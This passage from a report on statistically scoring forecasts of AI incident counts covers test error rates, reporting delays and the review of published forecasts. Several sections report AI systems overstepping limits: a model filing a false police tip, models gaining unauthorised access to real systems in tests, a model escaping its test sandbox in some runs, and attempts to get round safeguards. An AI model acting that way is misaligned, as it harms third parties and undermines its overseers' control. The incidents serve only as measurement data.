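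Coelho's simulations give similar figures. Two forecasters issued 99% intervals with equal expected scores, and over 250 outcomes the test wrongly favoured the narrower intervals in 12.0% of samples with bell-curve outcomes and 18.6% with heavier tails. The test's error rate was more than twice the intended rate in every design with fewer than 25 expected misses. If that threshold carries over to incidents, reaching 25 expected incidents would take 42 months at 0.6 incidents a month and 42 years at 0.05 a month.

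Real data show the same tilt. In 250-day comparisons of risk forecasts for seven stock indices, 18.4% of the significant results that favoured the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on all other days, compared with 6.9% of those that favoured the more cautious model.

A common small-sample correction multiplies DM by √((n − 1)/n) for forecasts one period ahead, which lowers the 1.37 above to 1.31. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a comparison of inflation forecasts, uses this correction because it treats 204 to 208 observations as a modest sample. The correction barely changes the bias. Coelho found that it and one other correction changed the error rates by at most 1.5 percentage points, because they adjust the variance and the problem is skewness. The differences are skewed because most periods slightly favour the lower forecast, while a few strongly favour the higher one.

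A bootstrap-t test mostly worked. The analyst draws many artificial samples from the observed score differences, calculates the statistic for each, and uses the spread of those values in place of the bell curve. This kept the error at or below 3.6% in all but the smallest design, where it was 6.4%. The test can't help when the record contains no incidents, because every artificial sample would also contain none.

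Heinrich-Mertsching, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules*, mention permutation tests as another option. In the simplest kind, the analyst randomly swaps the two forecasters' scores within each month and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the observed one. This happens in 19% of the 4,096 possible combinations of swaps for the example series, so this test doesn't separate the Poisson forecast from the all-zero one either. The test also assumes that a score difference of a given size is equally likely to favor either forecast, which is doubtful for differences this skewed.

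Dependence between periods causes a separate problem. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, simulated 50 periods in which a slowly changing variable drove the scores. When two forecasts were equally good, one common version of the test wrongly found a difference 5.5% of the time if the variable had no persistence, and 35% of the time if it kept 90% of its value from one period to the next. The power to detect a real difference also fell, from 89% without persistence to 21% when the variable kept 80% of its value.

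Coroneo and Iacone warn that naive benchmarks are the most likely to cause this. They compared a simple model of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2% over 44 quarters. One quarter ahead, the model's average squared error was 0.14 and the constant forecast's was 1.42. The test still failed to show that the model was better at short horizons, because the constant forecast was wrong in the same direction for years. A long-run average of deepfake incidents would also have been wrong in the same direction for years.

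### Fifteen years of Italian earthquakes

The earthquake comparison by Brehmer and colleagues shows what we can learn from a much longer record. It covers three individual models, LM, FCM and LG, and two weighted averages of them. Every day from April 2005 to May 2020, each model gave the expected number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more over the next seven days in each of 8,993 map cells. That gives 5,514 days and nearly 50 million forecasts per model, but only 262 earthquakes.

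| Model | Poisson score | Squared error | Gap to LM per earthquake | Gap to LM in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, weights from logistic regression | 2.69 | 0.8421 | −0.053 | −1.17 |
| LM | 2.71 | 0.8407 | 0 | 0 |
| Average, weights from past log scores | 2.73 | 0.8437 | 0.061 | 0.60 |
| FCM | 2.80 | 0.8459 | 0.253 | 1.56 |
| LG | 3.02 | 0.8465 | 0.925 | 2.45 |

The last two columns refer to the Poisson score, and a positive gap means the model did worse than LM. Only LG is significantly worse. The model with the best Poisson score is significantly better than every model except LM.

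The best forecaster differs between the two scores because squared error weights all thresholds for taking precautions equally, while the Poisson score weights a threshold θ by 1/θ. LM forecasts the most earthquakes and does best at high thresholds. Brehmer and colleagues consider the Poisson score more relevant because precautions against earthquakes become worthwhile at very small expected counts.

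FCM's gap per earthquake is 0.253, larger than the 0.193 per incident that a forecaster loses by halving a constant rate. If incidents were independent, that forecaster would be two standard errors behind after about 51 of them, but FCM is only 1.56 standard errors behind after 262 earthquakes. This is probably partly because earthquakes come in sequences, like those in central Italy in 2009 and 2016, so many of the 262 belong to the same few episodes. The difference between the models' forecasts also varies from cell to cell, which adds noise.

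Seismologists had previously used the T-test, which estimates the noise only from cells where earthquakes occurred. To check it, Brehmer and colleagues built two artificial forecasters of equal skill by tossing a coin each day to decide which got FCM's forecast and which got LG's. In 400 repetitions, the T-test found a significant difference 46.5% of the time at a nominal level of 10%. Using only Monday forecasts, so that the seven-day periods did not overlap, did not improve the result. The Diebold–Mariano test did not produce these excess false positives.

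Although the events supply nearly all the information, the estimate of the noise still has to include the empty periods. Brehmer and colleagues also added up the scores of all cells for each day before testing, because neighbouring cells are not independent. They say the number of periods the test needs is typically in the low thousands. A monthly series would take more than 80 years to reach a thousand.

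### Pooling categories

Combining many series shortens the wait. Twenty categories that each average 0.05 incidents a month together average one a month, so the time needed to tell a forecaster with the right rates from a rival who halves them all falls from 86 years to a little over four.

If the monthly counts of any two categories have a correlation of 0.1, though, the variance of the total is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times what it would be for independent categories. Ruling out the rival then takes about 149 incidents, or more than 12 years, and the twenty categories provide about as much evidence as seven independent ones. Pooling countries has the same weakness, since a popular new image generator could raise fraud in many of them at once.

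Summing the scores of all categories for each month before testing, as Brehmer and colleagues did with map cells, accounts for dependence between categories. It doesn't account for the dependence between months that arises when a bad year affects all of them. Coelho handled this by resampling whole calendar years, which is sound but leaves only as many independent units as there are years.

Pooling also raises the question of how much each category should count. The table shows each of three categories' share of the total expected penalty when a forecaster knows every Poisson rate exactly.

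| Score | Deepfakes, 13.2 a month | Self-driving, 0.6 a month | Rare category, 0.05 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPS | 83% | 15% | 2% |
| RPS after taking square roots | 45% | 47% | 7% |
| RPS after log(x + 1) | 37% | 55% | 8% |
| Log score | 69% | 26% | 5% |

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, propose transforming both the forecast and the outcome before scoring, for example with log(x + 1). The score stays proper because this amounts to redefining the forecast target. On European COVID-19 forecasts, the transformation noticeably changed the ranking of seven models. It penalised models more for missing the start of a wave and less for overshooting a peak, which may be what an incident forecaster wants.

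For counts, the transformed RPS is a threshold-weighted RPS that weights the question "Will there be more than k incidents?" by ln((k + 2)/(k + 1)). This weight is 0.69 for the first incident, 0.41 for the second and 0.07 for the fourteenth. The drawback is that differences between bad months and very bad ones barely affect the score.

The 1 in log(x + 1) is also a choice. Replacing it with 0.001 gives the question of whether any incidents happened about ten times the weight of the question of whether there were two or more, up from 1.7 times. Bosse and colleagues found that an offset that small gave the smallest countries the most weight, while a very large one restored the original weighting. They suggest plotting the effect of several offsets before choosing one.

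No transformation of the counts helps much with the rarest categories. If a category only ever has zero or one incident, transforming the counts multiplies its score by a constant, and the first incident in every other category is scaled by the same constant.

Scaling does change the balance. The organiser divides each category's score by a number fixed in advance, such as a baseline's average score over past years. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* notes that the M4 and M5 forecasting contests both used scaled scores for their interval or quantile forecasts. Bosse and colleagues allow scaling by past observations or by population, but scaling by the later outcome can make a score improper. Transforming the scores after calculating them can also make them improper. In Bosse and colleagues' example, taking logarithms of the scores rewarded overconfident forecasts.

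Scaling gives rare categories equal weight on average, but their scaled scores vary widely from month to month. For a category that averages 0.05 incidents a month, the RPS in a month with one incident is about 19 times the average, even for a forecaster who knows the rate. With twenty such categories, the scaled total depends mostly on which of them happened to have an incident.

Average ranks remove the units, but they ignore how much better one forecast scores than another. This favours the all-zero forecast, as it did in the conflict data. At 0.05 incidents a month, the average monthly rank is 1.05 for the all-zero forecast and 1.95 for the true Poisson distribution. Ranking the forecasts on yearly totals instead lowers the all-zero forecast's share of first places from 95% to 55%.

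The log score avoids part of this trouble because, as Bosse and colleagues point out, transforming the counts doesn't change the gap between two forecasters. Each category then contributes to the pooled result roughly in proportion to the evidence it supplies. But if a rival forecasts half of each of the three rates in the table, 95% of the expected gap comes from deepfakes. A pooled result would show very little about the rare category, so organisers should also publish the scores for each category.

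### Yearly totals

Scoring yearly counts also puts more incidents into each observation, but it doesn't change the log score gap between two forecasters who give constant Poisson rates. Summed over months, D is (a − 1) · nL − Y · ln a, where Y is the total number of incidents, so the gap is the same whether the organiser scores twelve months or one year.

Under the RPS, scoring yearly totals instead of monthly counts helps tell forecasters apart. At 0.05 incidents a month, a forecaster who knows the rate scores 5% better than the all-zero forecast on monthly counts and 36.5% better on yearly totals. However, the time until the expected gap reaches two standard errors falls only from about 26 years to about 20.

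Scoring yearly totals gives no credit for timing. Suppose the true rate alternates between 0.2 and 1.0 incidents a month. One forecaster knows this and the other always forecasts 0.6. Both expect 7.2 incidents a year, so their yearly scores are identical no matter how many years are scored. Monthly log scores would put the better forecaster two standard errors ahead after about 47 months. Brehmer and colleagues prefer scoring earthquake forecasts by map cell for a similar reason, since a model that forecasts too many earthquakes in one region and too few in another can look accurate on the national total.

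Yearly totals also leave few score differences for estimating the noise, only ten after a decade. It is better to collect and score forecasts monthly, and sum the score differences by year only for the test. This still rewards forecasters for getting the timing right and accounts for correlation between months in the same year, although ten yearly sums are still little data for any test.

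## What does a zero in an incident database mean?

All the scores so far use the recorded count as the outcome, but incidents may have happened in months for which the AI Incident Database lists none. For self-driving cars, we can check how far off such zeros are, because California requires companies testing these cars to report their collisions.

### The database against California's collision reports

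Companies testing autonomous vehicles on California's public roads must report any collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year. The DMV records a collision whether or not a journalist hears about it. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the database's self-driving incidents over 85 months.

The database has no incident in 46 of those months, while the DMV has at least one collision in every month. (Elsewhere the paper gives the DMV's range as 0 to 22 a month, which contradicts this.) Three tests looked for a connection between the two series:

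- **Correlation.** The monthly counts correlate at 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Shifting the database series by two months, to allow for late news coverage, raises this to 0.199. No shift of up to six months in either direction gives a statistically significant result.
- **Phases.** A fixed rule sorts each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", by the level and recent trend of the count. The two series get the same phase in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.062, barely above zero.
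- **Turning points.** An algorithm that looks for abrupt shifts in the average found three in the database and five in the DMV series. Only two coincide.

In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the DMV record, which had been running at six to eight a month, fell to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, the monthly average for all self-driving incidents was about a third of an incident higher over the next six months, a change that could easily be due to chance.

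The low kappa for the phases partly reflects the many zeros in the database. The rule puts every month without an incident into a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". The database has 46 such months out of 85 and the DMV series has none, so the two could not agree in those months. They agreed in 13 of the other 39.

The two records also count different things. The database covers incidents anywhere and includes Teslas under human supervision, while the DMV covers only test vehicles in California but counts every collision. If a human driver runs into the back of a stationary test car, the DMV counts it, but the database's editors might not, because they ask whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. Some of the 46 zeros may therefore be correct by the database's definition.

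Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know the industry can learn more from the database than the statistics show. By reading the reports behind the counts, they identified Waymo's start in California in 2016, Cruise's in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023, and two of these match turning points in the DMV series. But they had already analysed the DMV series, so this was not a blind test.

### Miles driven

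The number of incidents also depends on exposure, the amount of use over which incidents can occur. If cars drive twice as far and are no safer per mile, we should expect twice as many incidents:

expected count = rate per mile × miles driven

From December 2020 to November 2024, cars drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the database has 39 self-driving incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The same rate implies very different numbers of empty months, depending on how much the cars drive:

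| Miles in the month | Expected incidents | Chance of an empty month | Rates that an empty month rules out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.17 | 85% | above 30 per million miles |
| 490,000 (the average) | 0.81 | 44% | above 6 per million miles |
| 1,050,000 (August 2023, the peak) | 1.75 | 17% | above 3 per million miles |

The last column applies the rule of three to miles instead of months. A month with no recorded incidents is almost no evidence of safety if few miles were driven.

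The incident rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month, while the raw counts stayed flat. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that wider deployment, not greater danger, drives the counts. That is plausible, but the fall is not statistically significant (p = 0.274). The mileage also covers only California, while the incidents include other places. So 1.67 incidents per million miles is not a real accident rate, and it is not directly comparable with the roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles that the paper mentions for human drivers.

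Deepfakes have no measure of use equivalent to miles driven. Abraham and colleagues instead used the number of "stars" that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given eight popular deepfake tools, halving each star's weight every two years. After this adjustment, risk between February and September 2025, the period with the most incidents, was close to its long-run average because the number of stars had increased too. The paper leaves open whether deepfakes had become less risky per use or stars had simply accumulated faster than incidents.

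Where good exposure data exist, an organiser can ask forecasters for a rate per million miles, wait for the published mileage, and score a Poisson distribution whose mean is the rate times the actual miles. Forecasters then don't lose points for failing to predict how far a company's cars would drive. Someone who has to staff an emergency service still needs a forecast of the count, which requires forecasting both the rate and the mileage.

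### Right about the world, wrong about the record

Suppose the true number of events in a month follows a Poisson distribution with mean L, and the database records each event independently with probability q. The chance of y recorded incidents is a sum over every possible true number n:

P(Y = y) = Σ [e^(−L) · Lⁿ / n!] · [n! / (y! (n − y)!)] · q^y · (1 − q)^(n−y)

The n! cancels. Writing m for the number of missed events, n − y, leaves

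P(Y = y) = [e^(−L) · (qL)^y / y!] · Σ [L(1 − q)]^m / m!

The remaining sum is e^(L(1−q)), so

P(Y = y) = e^(−qL) · (qL)^y / y!

The recorded count is again Poisson, with mean qL. Statisticians call this thinning.

The DMV data contain 793 collision reports, or about nine a month if they span the 85 months. To use a round number, suppose there are ten events a month on average and the database records 6% of them at random. Its counts then follow a Poisson distribution with mean 0.6. The table gives the expected ranked probability score (RPS) of three forecasts for each number the organiser could use as the outcome.

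| Forecast | Scored against the events | Scored against the database |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson with mean 10 | 1.77 | 7.63 |
| Poisson with mean 0.6 | 9.02 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 10 | 0.6 |

A forecaster who is exactly right about the events scores almost 13 times as badly against the database as one who always predicts zero. But a forecast that is exactly right about the database would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know how often the cars crash, so forecasters have to specify which record they are predicting.

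Thinning also makes a single zero weak evidence that few incidents occurred. With Poisson counts, the number of missed events is independent of the number recorded, so a month with no recorded incidents has an expected 9.4 real events, and a month with two has 11.4.

The correlation of 0.123 that Abraham and colleagues found could arise even if the database is a fair but very small sample of the collisions. If the true rate is constant, a random 6% sample of the events correlates with the full series at √0.06, or about 0.24. With 85 months, chance can move a correlation by about 0.2 either way.

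The record can be used to estimate only the product qL, so if the count doubles, there could have been twice as many accidents or twice as much press attention. The record also hides clustering. If the real events follow a negative binomial distribution with mean 10 and r = 2, their variance is six times their mean. After thinning to a mean of 0.6, with r still 2, the variance is only 1.3 times the mean. The self-driving records look nearly Poisson, but this is weak evidence about whether real collisions come in clusters.

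Databases don't record events at random. Abraham and colleagues note that the database under-represents minor events and over-represents high-profile ones, so it probably captures a larger share of serious crashes than of minor ones. Press attention also rises and falls. If q changes from month to month, the recorded counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, even if the events themselves don't. News reports matter partly because the companies involved often disclose little. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found insufficient reporting by both the developers and the users of AI systems.

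### Late reports

Some zeros are temporary, because an incident can go unreported for months. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. Two days later the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes this kind of behaviour and three others.

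Suppose a contest covered incidents of this kind, and the organiser scored July at the end of August, when the count was zero. If the database's editors later enter the tip under July, the count becomes one, and the log score of the all-zero forecast goes from perfect to infinitely bad.

An incident appears in a database only after someone discovers it, someone discloses it and the database's editors enter it, and any of these steps can be delayed. OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in October 2026. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had not discovered or disclosed two that it flagged as "critical" until months later. A note in the AI Incident Database (2026) explains that Anthropic disclosed one event on 7 April 2026, but the event got its own incident number only on 30 July, 114 days later. Most of the press coverage had been about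 the model's general hacking ability.

The delay between an incident and its report differs greatly between categories. Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake incidents since 2021 had a median delay of one day and a mean of 17 days, with 97.7% reported within four months. Self-driving incidents had a mean delay of 170 days, but a long tail of very late reports pulls up that mean. The log-normal curve that the paper fits to the self-driving delays has a median of about 17 days, if its unit is days. The true tail may be even longer, since the paper leaves out delays of more than five years.

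The next table uses that curve to show how a month with an expected final count of 0.6 would look as time passes.

| Time since the incidents | Share reported | Chance that the month looks empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 59% | 70% |
| 3 months | 74% | 64% |
| 6 months | 82% | 61% |
| 1 year | 88% | 59% |
| Eventually | 100% | 55% |

These shares are rough. The paper's correction for late reports covers only the last six months, because 95% of the observed delays were no longer than that, but its fitted curve implies that only 82% of delays are that short.

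### Nowcasting

Nowcasting means estimating what a recent count will be once the late reports are in. The simplest method divides the count so far by the share of reports that should have arrived. If half the reports should be in and the count is two, the estimate is four. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues allow this correction to raise the latest month's count by up to five times.

Correcting counts by division works badly when the counts are sparse. Zero divided by anything is still zero, so the correction never changes an empty month, but it could turn a single incident into five, more than any month in the self-driving series has. That series ends in February 2025 with an adjusted count of four, which appears to be the only four in the series. The highest monthly count in the data may therefore be one or two recorded incidents scaled up by the correction.

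Adding the expected number of missing incidents works better than multiplying the reported count. By the thinning property of the Poisson distribution, the number still to come is Poisson with mean μ(1 − G), where μ is the expected final count and G is the expected share reported so far. For a month-old zero with μ = 0.6 and G = 59%, the mean number of missing incidents is 0.25. The month has a 78% chance of staying at zero, a 19% chance of ending with one incident and a 3% chance of ending with two or more.

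This estimate is a predictive distribution, so an organiser can score it when the record is more complete. But an organiser should not score other people's forecasts against a nowcast, because it depends on the nowcaster's guess at μ. Forecasters who shared that guess would have an advantage.

### Which version of the record?

Totals for past years also change. The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025) gave the AI Incident Database's total for 2024 as 265, while Stanford HAI's figure is 233. For 2025, Voice&Data (2026) reported 346 incidents early in the new year, and Stanford HAI later gave 362. The gaps may come from late entries, corrections, or different rules for assigning an incident to a year. They affect trend estimates, since 362 is a 55% rise from 233 but a 37% rise from 265. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*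 notes that the database is continuously updated, including for past years.

Naming a frozen version of the data before the contest starts solves this problem. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), for example, has the version date 20 April 2026 and covers 2012 to 2025. Anyone can download it later and recalculate a score. The AI Incident Database also offers downloadable snapshots.

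Each month's count should have the same time to fill up before it is scored. If an organiser scores a whole year's forecasts on the following 31 January, the January count has had a year and the December count one month. By the curve above, December would show zero incidents 70% of the time and January 59%, which gives the all-zero forecast an undeserved advantage for the later months. Scoring every month from a snapshot taken six months after it ends avoids this.

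Waiting longer gives a more complete count, but the gain shrinks over time. For self-driving incidents, waiting a year instead of six months would raise the share reported from 82% to 88%. Forecasters need to know in advance when the count will be taken, because the best forecast depends on it. If the final count averages 0.6, the forecast for a six-month count should have a mean of about 0.49.

### What else moves the count?

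Some harms are not single events with clear dates, so incident counts depend partly on editorial rules. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It isn't clear when the algorithm's part in the decisions began or when the harm ended. Editors could count the whole scandal as one incident or count each family separately, which would give a very large number. Similar crashes raise the same problem when investigators report on them as a group without details of each one. A proposed category in the database, the "variant", covers repeated failures that share their causes, harms and systems with a known incident. Moving a few cases into or out of that category would change a sparse monthly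 series even if the events themselves were the same.

In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to the company, as quoted by Willison (2026), it found three incidents involving six runs, and four of those runs affected the same organisation. The count is therefore three or six, depending on whether the unit is the incident or the run. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model when it is spread over many people.

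**Search effort.** That first search missed an incident from January 2026 because it had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the incident in August and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated scan flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. A zero after such a search is much stronger evidence that no incident occurred than a zero in a database that relies on news stories, although here Anthropic was using Claude to examine its own model.

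The OECD's automated monitor listed about 16,358 incidents and hazards in July 2026. The AI Incident Database, which relies on human editors, had reached incident number 1,253 by the end of October 2025, as Atherton reports. Even in the human-edited database, a language model assigns incidents to categories such as fraud, according to MIT. In a category with 0.6 incidents a month, relabelling one incident can turn a zero into a one. An organiser who scores forecasts by category should therefore freeze the labels along with the counts.

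The AI Incident Database has run on a tight budget, and its hosting costs jumped in December 2025. McGregor (2026) appeals for sponsors in *Funding the AIID*. If the money ran short and editors worked fewer hours, they would record fewer incidents, and a forecaster would see a decline that had nothing to do with AI.

In autumn 2026, the number of incidents reported to be under investigation was thousands of times the number of reports OpenAI formally released. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The incidents occurred in internal tests and in the real world, and they include failed attempts to get around safeguards. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm. OpenAI formally released six reports in September,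 according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* (2026), and four more in October.

The large counts mostly reflect how much testing companies do. Mills reports that companies perform hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its secure test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment. Anthropic had designed that experiment so that the model could not complete the task without escaping. At that rate, 100,000 such runs would produce 1,500 incidents and 200,000 would produce 3,000. Forecasters competing on this count would therefore mostly be predicting how much testing a company does.

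### Reports required by law

Mandatory reporting should make zeros more informative, as it does for self-driving tests in California, but only for the events that the law covers. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main rules on AI as they stood in mid-2026:

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | "Serious incidents": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
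| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" with the most advanced models: theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version would have applied only to harms such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

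These definitions are much narrower than those of the public databases. The EU's covers mainly harm that has already happened, while California's also includes one kind of deception even if it harmed no one. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably not count as an incident under either law, since the message went to a spam folder and injured nobody. The AI Incident Database, which accepts near harms, could include it.

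Neither law has yet produced a public series of counts to compare with California's 793 collision reports. When such counts appear, most months may well have no reports, because the thresholds are high. A zero would mean that no company reported an event above the threshold. That would be stronger evidence that no such event occurred than a lack of news coverage, but it would still depend on companies noticing what their systems do and classifying it correctly.

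A new reporting duty can also make new counts incomparable with old ones. If a law raised the recorded share of events from 6% to 100%, a category with ten events a month would go from 0.6 recorded incidents to 10, though the number of events had not changed. Every forecaster who had learned from the old counts would score badly, and those scores would not measure their skill. If organisers keep scoring the old record alongside the new one for a while, they can estimate how much of the jump comes from the law.

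## How have forecasts of AI incidents been scored so far?

At least three research teams have published forecasts of AI incident counts. One tested its forecasts on past years, but none used a proper scoring rule. Forecasting platforms have also asked their users about incidents. Some of the forecast periods have now ended, so we can start comparing the forecasts with recorded incidents.

### A hackathon model of yearly totals

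The winning team at a November 2025 hackathon on AI forecasting modelled the yearly totals of the AI Incident Database with a Poisson regression, in which the expected count grows by a constant factor each year. The team included a change of trend in 2021 and gave recent years extra weight. A second model divided each total among seven risk domains, such as misinformation or privacy. Simulations then produced a median and a 90% interval for each year up to 2030.

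To test the model, the team fitted it to the data up to 2021 and forecast 2022, then did the same for 2023 and 2024. The baseline was the average of the previous three years, scaled up by recent growth. The baseline's error for 2022 in this table follows from its reported average:

| Year | Incidents in the team's data | Model's forecast | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | about 3 |
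| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |
| MAE | | | 15.7 | 26.4 |
| RMSE over the three years | | | 18.4 | 34.1 |

The team reports a MAPE of 10.6% for the model and 14.3% for the baseline. MAPE's faults matter little at counts this high. The team also reports an RMSE of 15.7, the same as the MAE, because they took the square root separately for each year, and the root of a single squared error is the absolute error. Over all three years, the model's RMSE is √((7² + 29² + 11²)/3), or 18.4.

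The model also does better on Poisson deviance, which suits forecasts of an average, scoring 2.5 against 6.8. A forecaster who knew the true rates would expect a deviance of about 1.

All of the model's lead comes from 2024. The baseline was closer in both 2022 and 2023, with a mean absolute error of 12 over the two years, against 18 for the model. The team also knew the later counts when it placed the change of trend in 2021, so a forecaster working at the end of 2021 could not easily have built the same model.

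The team adjusted an uncertainty setting until the 90% intervals contained all three outcomes, so their perfect coverage is not evidence of calibration. At a setting of about 0.60, the intervals missed the 2023 outcome, and the team chose 0.686. The final intervals had an average relative width of 1.68, which presumably means they were on average 1.68 times as wide as the counts.

The tuning achieved this coverage with intervals so wide that they would average roughly 250 on the interval score, a proper score on which lower is better. Plain Poisson intervals around the same three forecasts would run from 76 to 107, 102 to 138 and 181 to 228. They would miss the 2023 count by 11 incidents, for a penalty of 220, but would still average only 111, less than half the score of the tuned intervals.

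The interval for 2030 runs from about 1,250 to 2,500 around a median of 1,902, so its width is only 0.66 times the median. This is proportionally much narrower than the one-year-ahead intervals, although uncertainty should grow with the forecast horizon.

The model's median forecast for 2025 was 302 incidents, 17% below the 362 that Stanford HAI later reported. However, the two numbers come from different versions of the database. The team's data had 215 incidents for 2024, while Stanford HAI's has 233. Comparing growth rates partly avoids this problem. The team forecast a 40% rise, and the rise in Stanford HAI's figures was 55%.

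The count for 2025 has kept growing since then. At least 37 of the 148 incidents that Atherton lists as new between May and July 2026 happened in 2025. Adding them to 362 gives about 400, which makes the forecast about 24% too low.

The forecast also had an advantage over the tests because most of 2025 had passed by November. The team's method scales up the year's partial count using the share of incidents that earlier years had recorded by the same month. The team switched this step off in its tests, so they don't show how well it works. The team also warned that late reports make the partial count too low.

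The headline result was that incidents would increase 6 to 11 times by 2030, relative to the 2024 total of 215. Relative to 362 incidents, the same forecast interval for 2030 means an increase of 3.5 to 7 times. Anyone who scores the forecast in 2031 should therefore use the interval, not the multiple.

This forecast is the easiest of the three teams' to rescore because the code is public and the simulations produce random draws, from which an organiser can calculate a ranked probability score (RPS) for each year. The organiser would otherwise need only a frozen version of the database.

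Scoring the forecasts for the seven risk domains also requires labels, which MIT publishes for every incident in the database. These forecasts may be less accurate than the forecasts of total incidents. The model's median for socioeconomic and environmental harms rises from 4 incidents in 2024 to 20 in 2025, while its median for malicious use falls from 83 to 76. But MIT finds that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, a large part of malicious use, made up a growing share of incidents every year from 2021 to 2025.

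In the simulations, a domain's count also never falls from one forecast year to the next. Between 2023 and 2024, the counts fell in two of the seven domains, from 14 to 12 for privacy and from 5 to 4 for socioeconomic harms. A log score for the whole path to 2030 would be infinite if any domain's count fell from one forecast year to the next.

### Three scenarios for the OECD monitor

Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, wanted to know whether regulators could keep up with reports of AI risks. They took monthly counts from the OECD's monitor for January 2018 to October 2024. The counts rose from about 20 a month in 2018 to more than 500 in late 2023, with a peak of 844 in early 2024. Using exponential smoothing, they drew up three scenarios for 2030:

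- more than 2,500 incidents a month if AI spreads unchecked
- around 1,000 a month if regulation slows the growth
- fewer than at the time of writing if regulation is strong

The forecasting section does not test the forecast on past months or assign probabilities to the scenarios. Almost any 2030 count would be close to one of the scenarios, so almost no outcome could show that the forecast was wrong.

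The monitor's later figures are not good evidence for the third scenario, because they come from a different series than the one Cebrian and colleagues used. Stanford HAI gives a peak of 435 incidents for January 2026 and a six-month average of 326, both far below 844. But January 2026 is the highest month since 2020 in Stanford HAI's chart, so its figures for early 2024 must also be below 435. Stanford HAI searched the monitor only for incidents, while Cebrian and colleagues also counted hazards. The OECD may also have lowered past totals by changing how it groups news articles into events.

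Even with a matching series, it would take years to tell the scenarios apart. Monthly incidents would have to grow about 12% a year to rise from 500 at the end of 2023 to 1,000 in 2030, and about 31% a year to reach 2,500. After two years, the two paths would be at about 630 and 860. The monitor recorded 844 in one month of early 2024, so a single busy month could not show which path the counts were on.

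Cebrian and colleagues also forecast incidents by the principle they violate. They expect more than 1,000 incidents a month involving robustness and digital security by 2030, but 1,000 a month is the most the middle scenario projects for all incidents combined. A scorer would need to know which scenario this forecast belongs to.

The scenarios could be scored if the forecasters stated a probability for each range of counts in a named month. Alternatively, someone could rerun the published code on the data up to October 2024, turn the smoothing model's errors into a predictive distribution, and calculate the RPS for every month since. That would require an export of the monitor's data with the same filters and grouping as the original. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) cannot replace this export because it tracks how the share of coverage shifts among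 14 themes, not the number of incidents.

### Self-driving cars

Abraham and colleagues forecast 0.8 self-driving incidents for each month from March 2025 to February 2026, with a 95% interval of −0.9 to 2.5, which includes impossible negative counts. They chose the model from four candidates by how well it fitted past data, with a penalty for extra parameters. They published the paper in April 2026, after the forecast period had ended, but did not compare the forecast with the outcome.

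The CRPS can score the forecast directly as a bell curve with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.87, even though about 18% of that curve lies below zero. In a month with no incidents, the bell curve scores 0.48, compared with 0.34 for a Poisson distribution with the same mean (lower is better). If incidents arrive at a rate of 0.8 a month, the bell curve's average score is about 9% worse than the Poisson's, so the impossible negative values are a modest fault.

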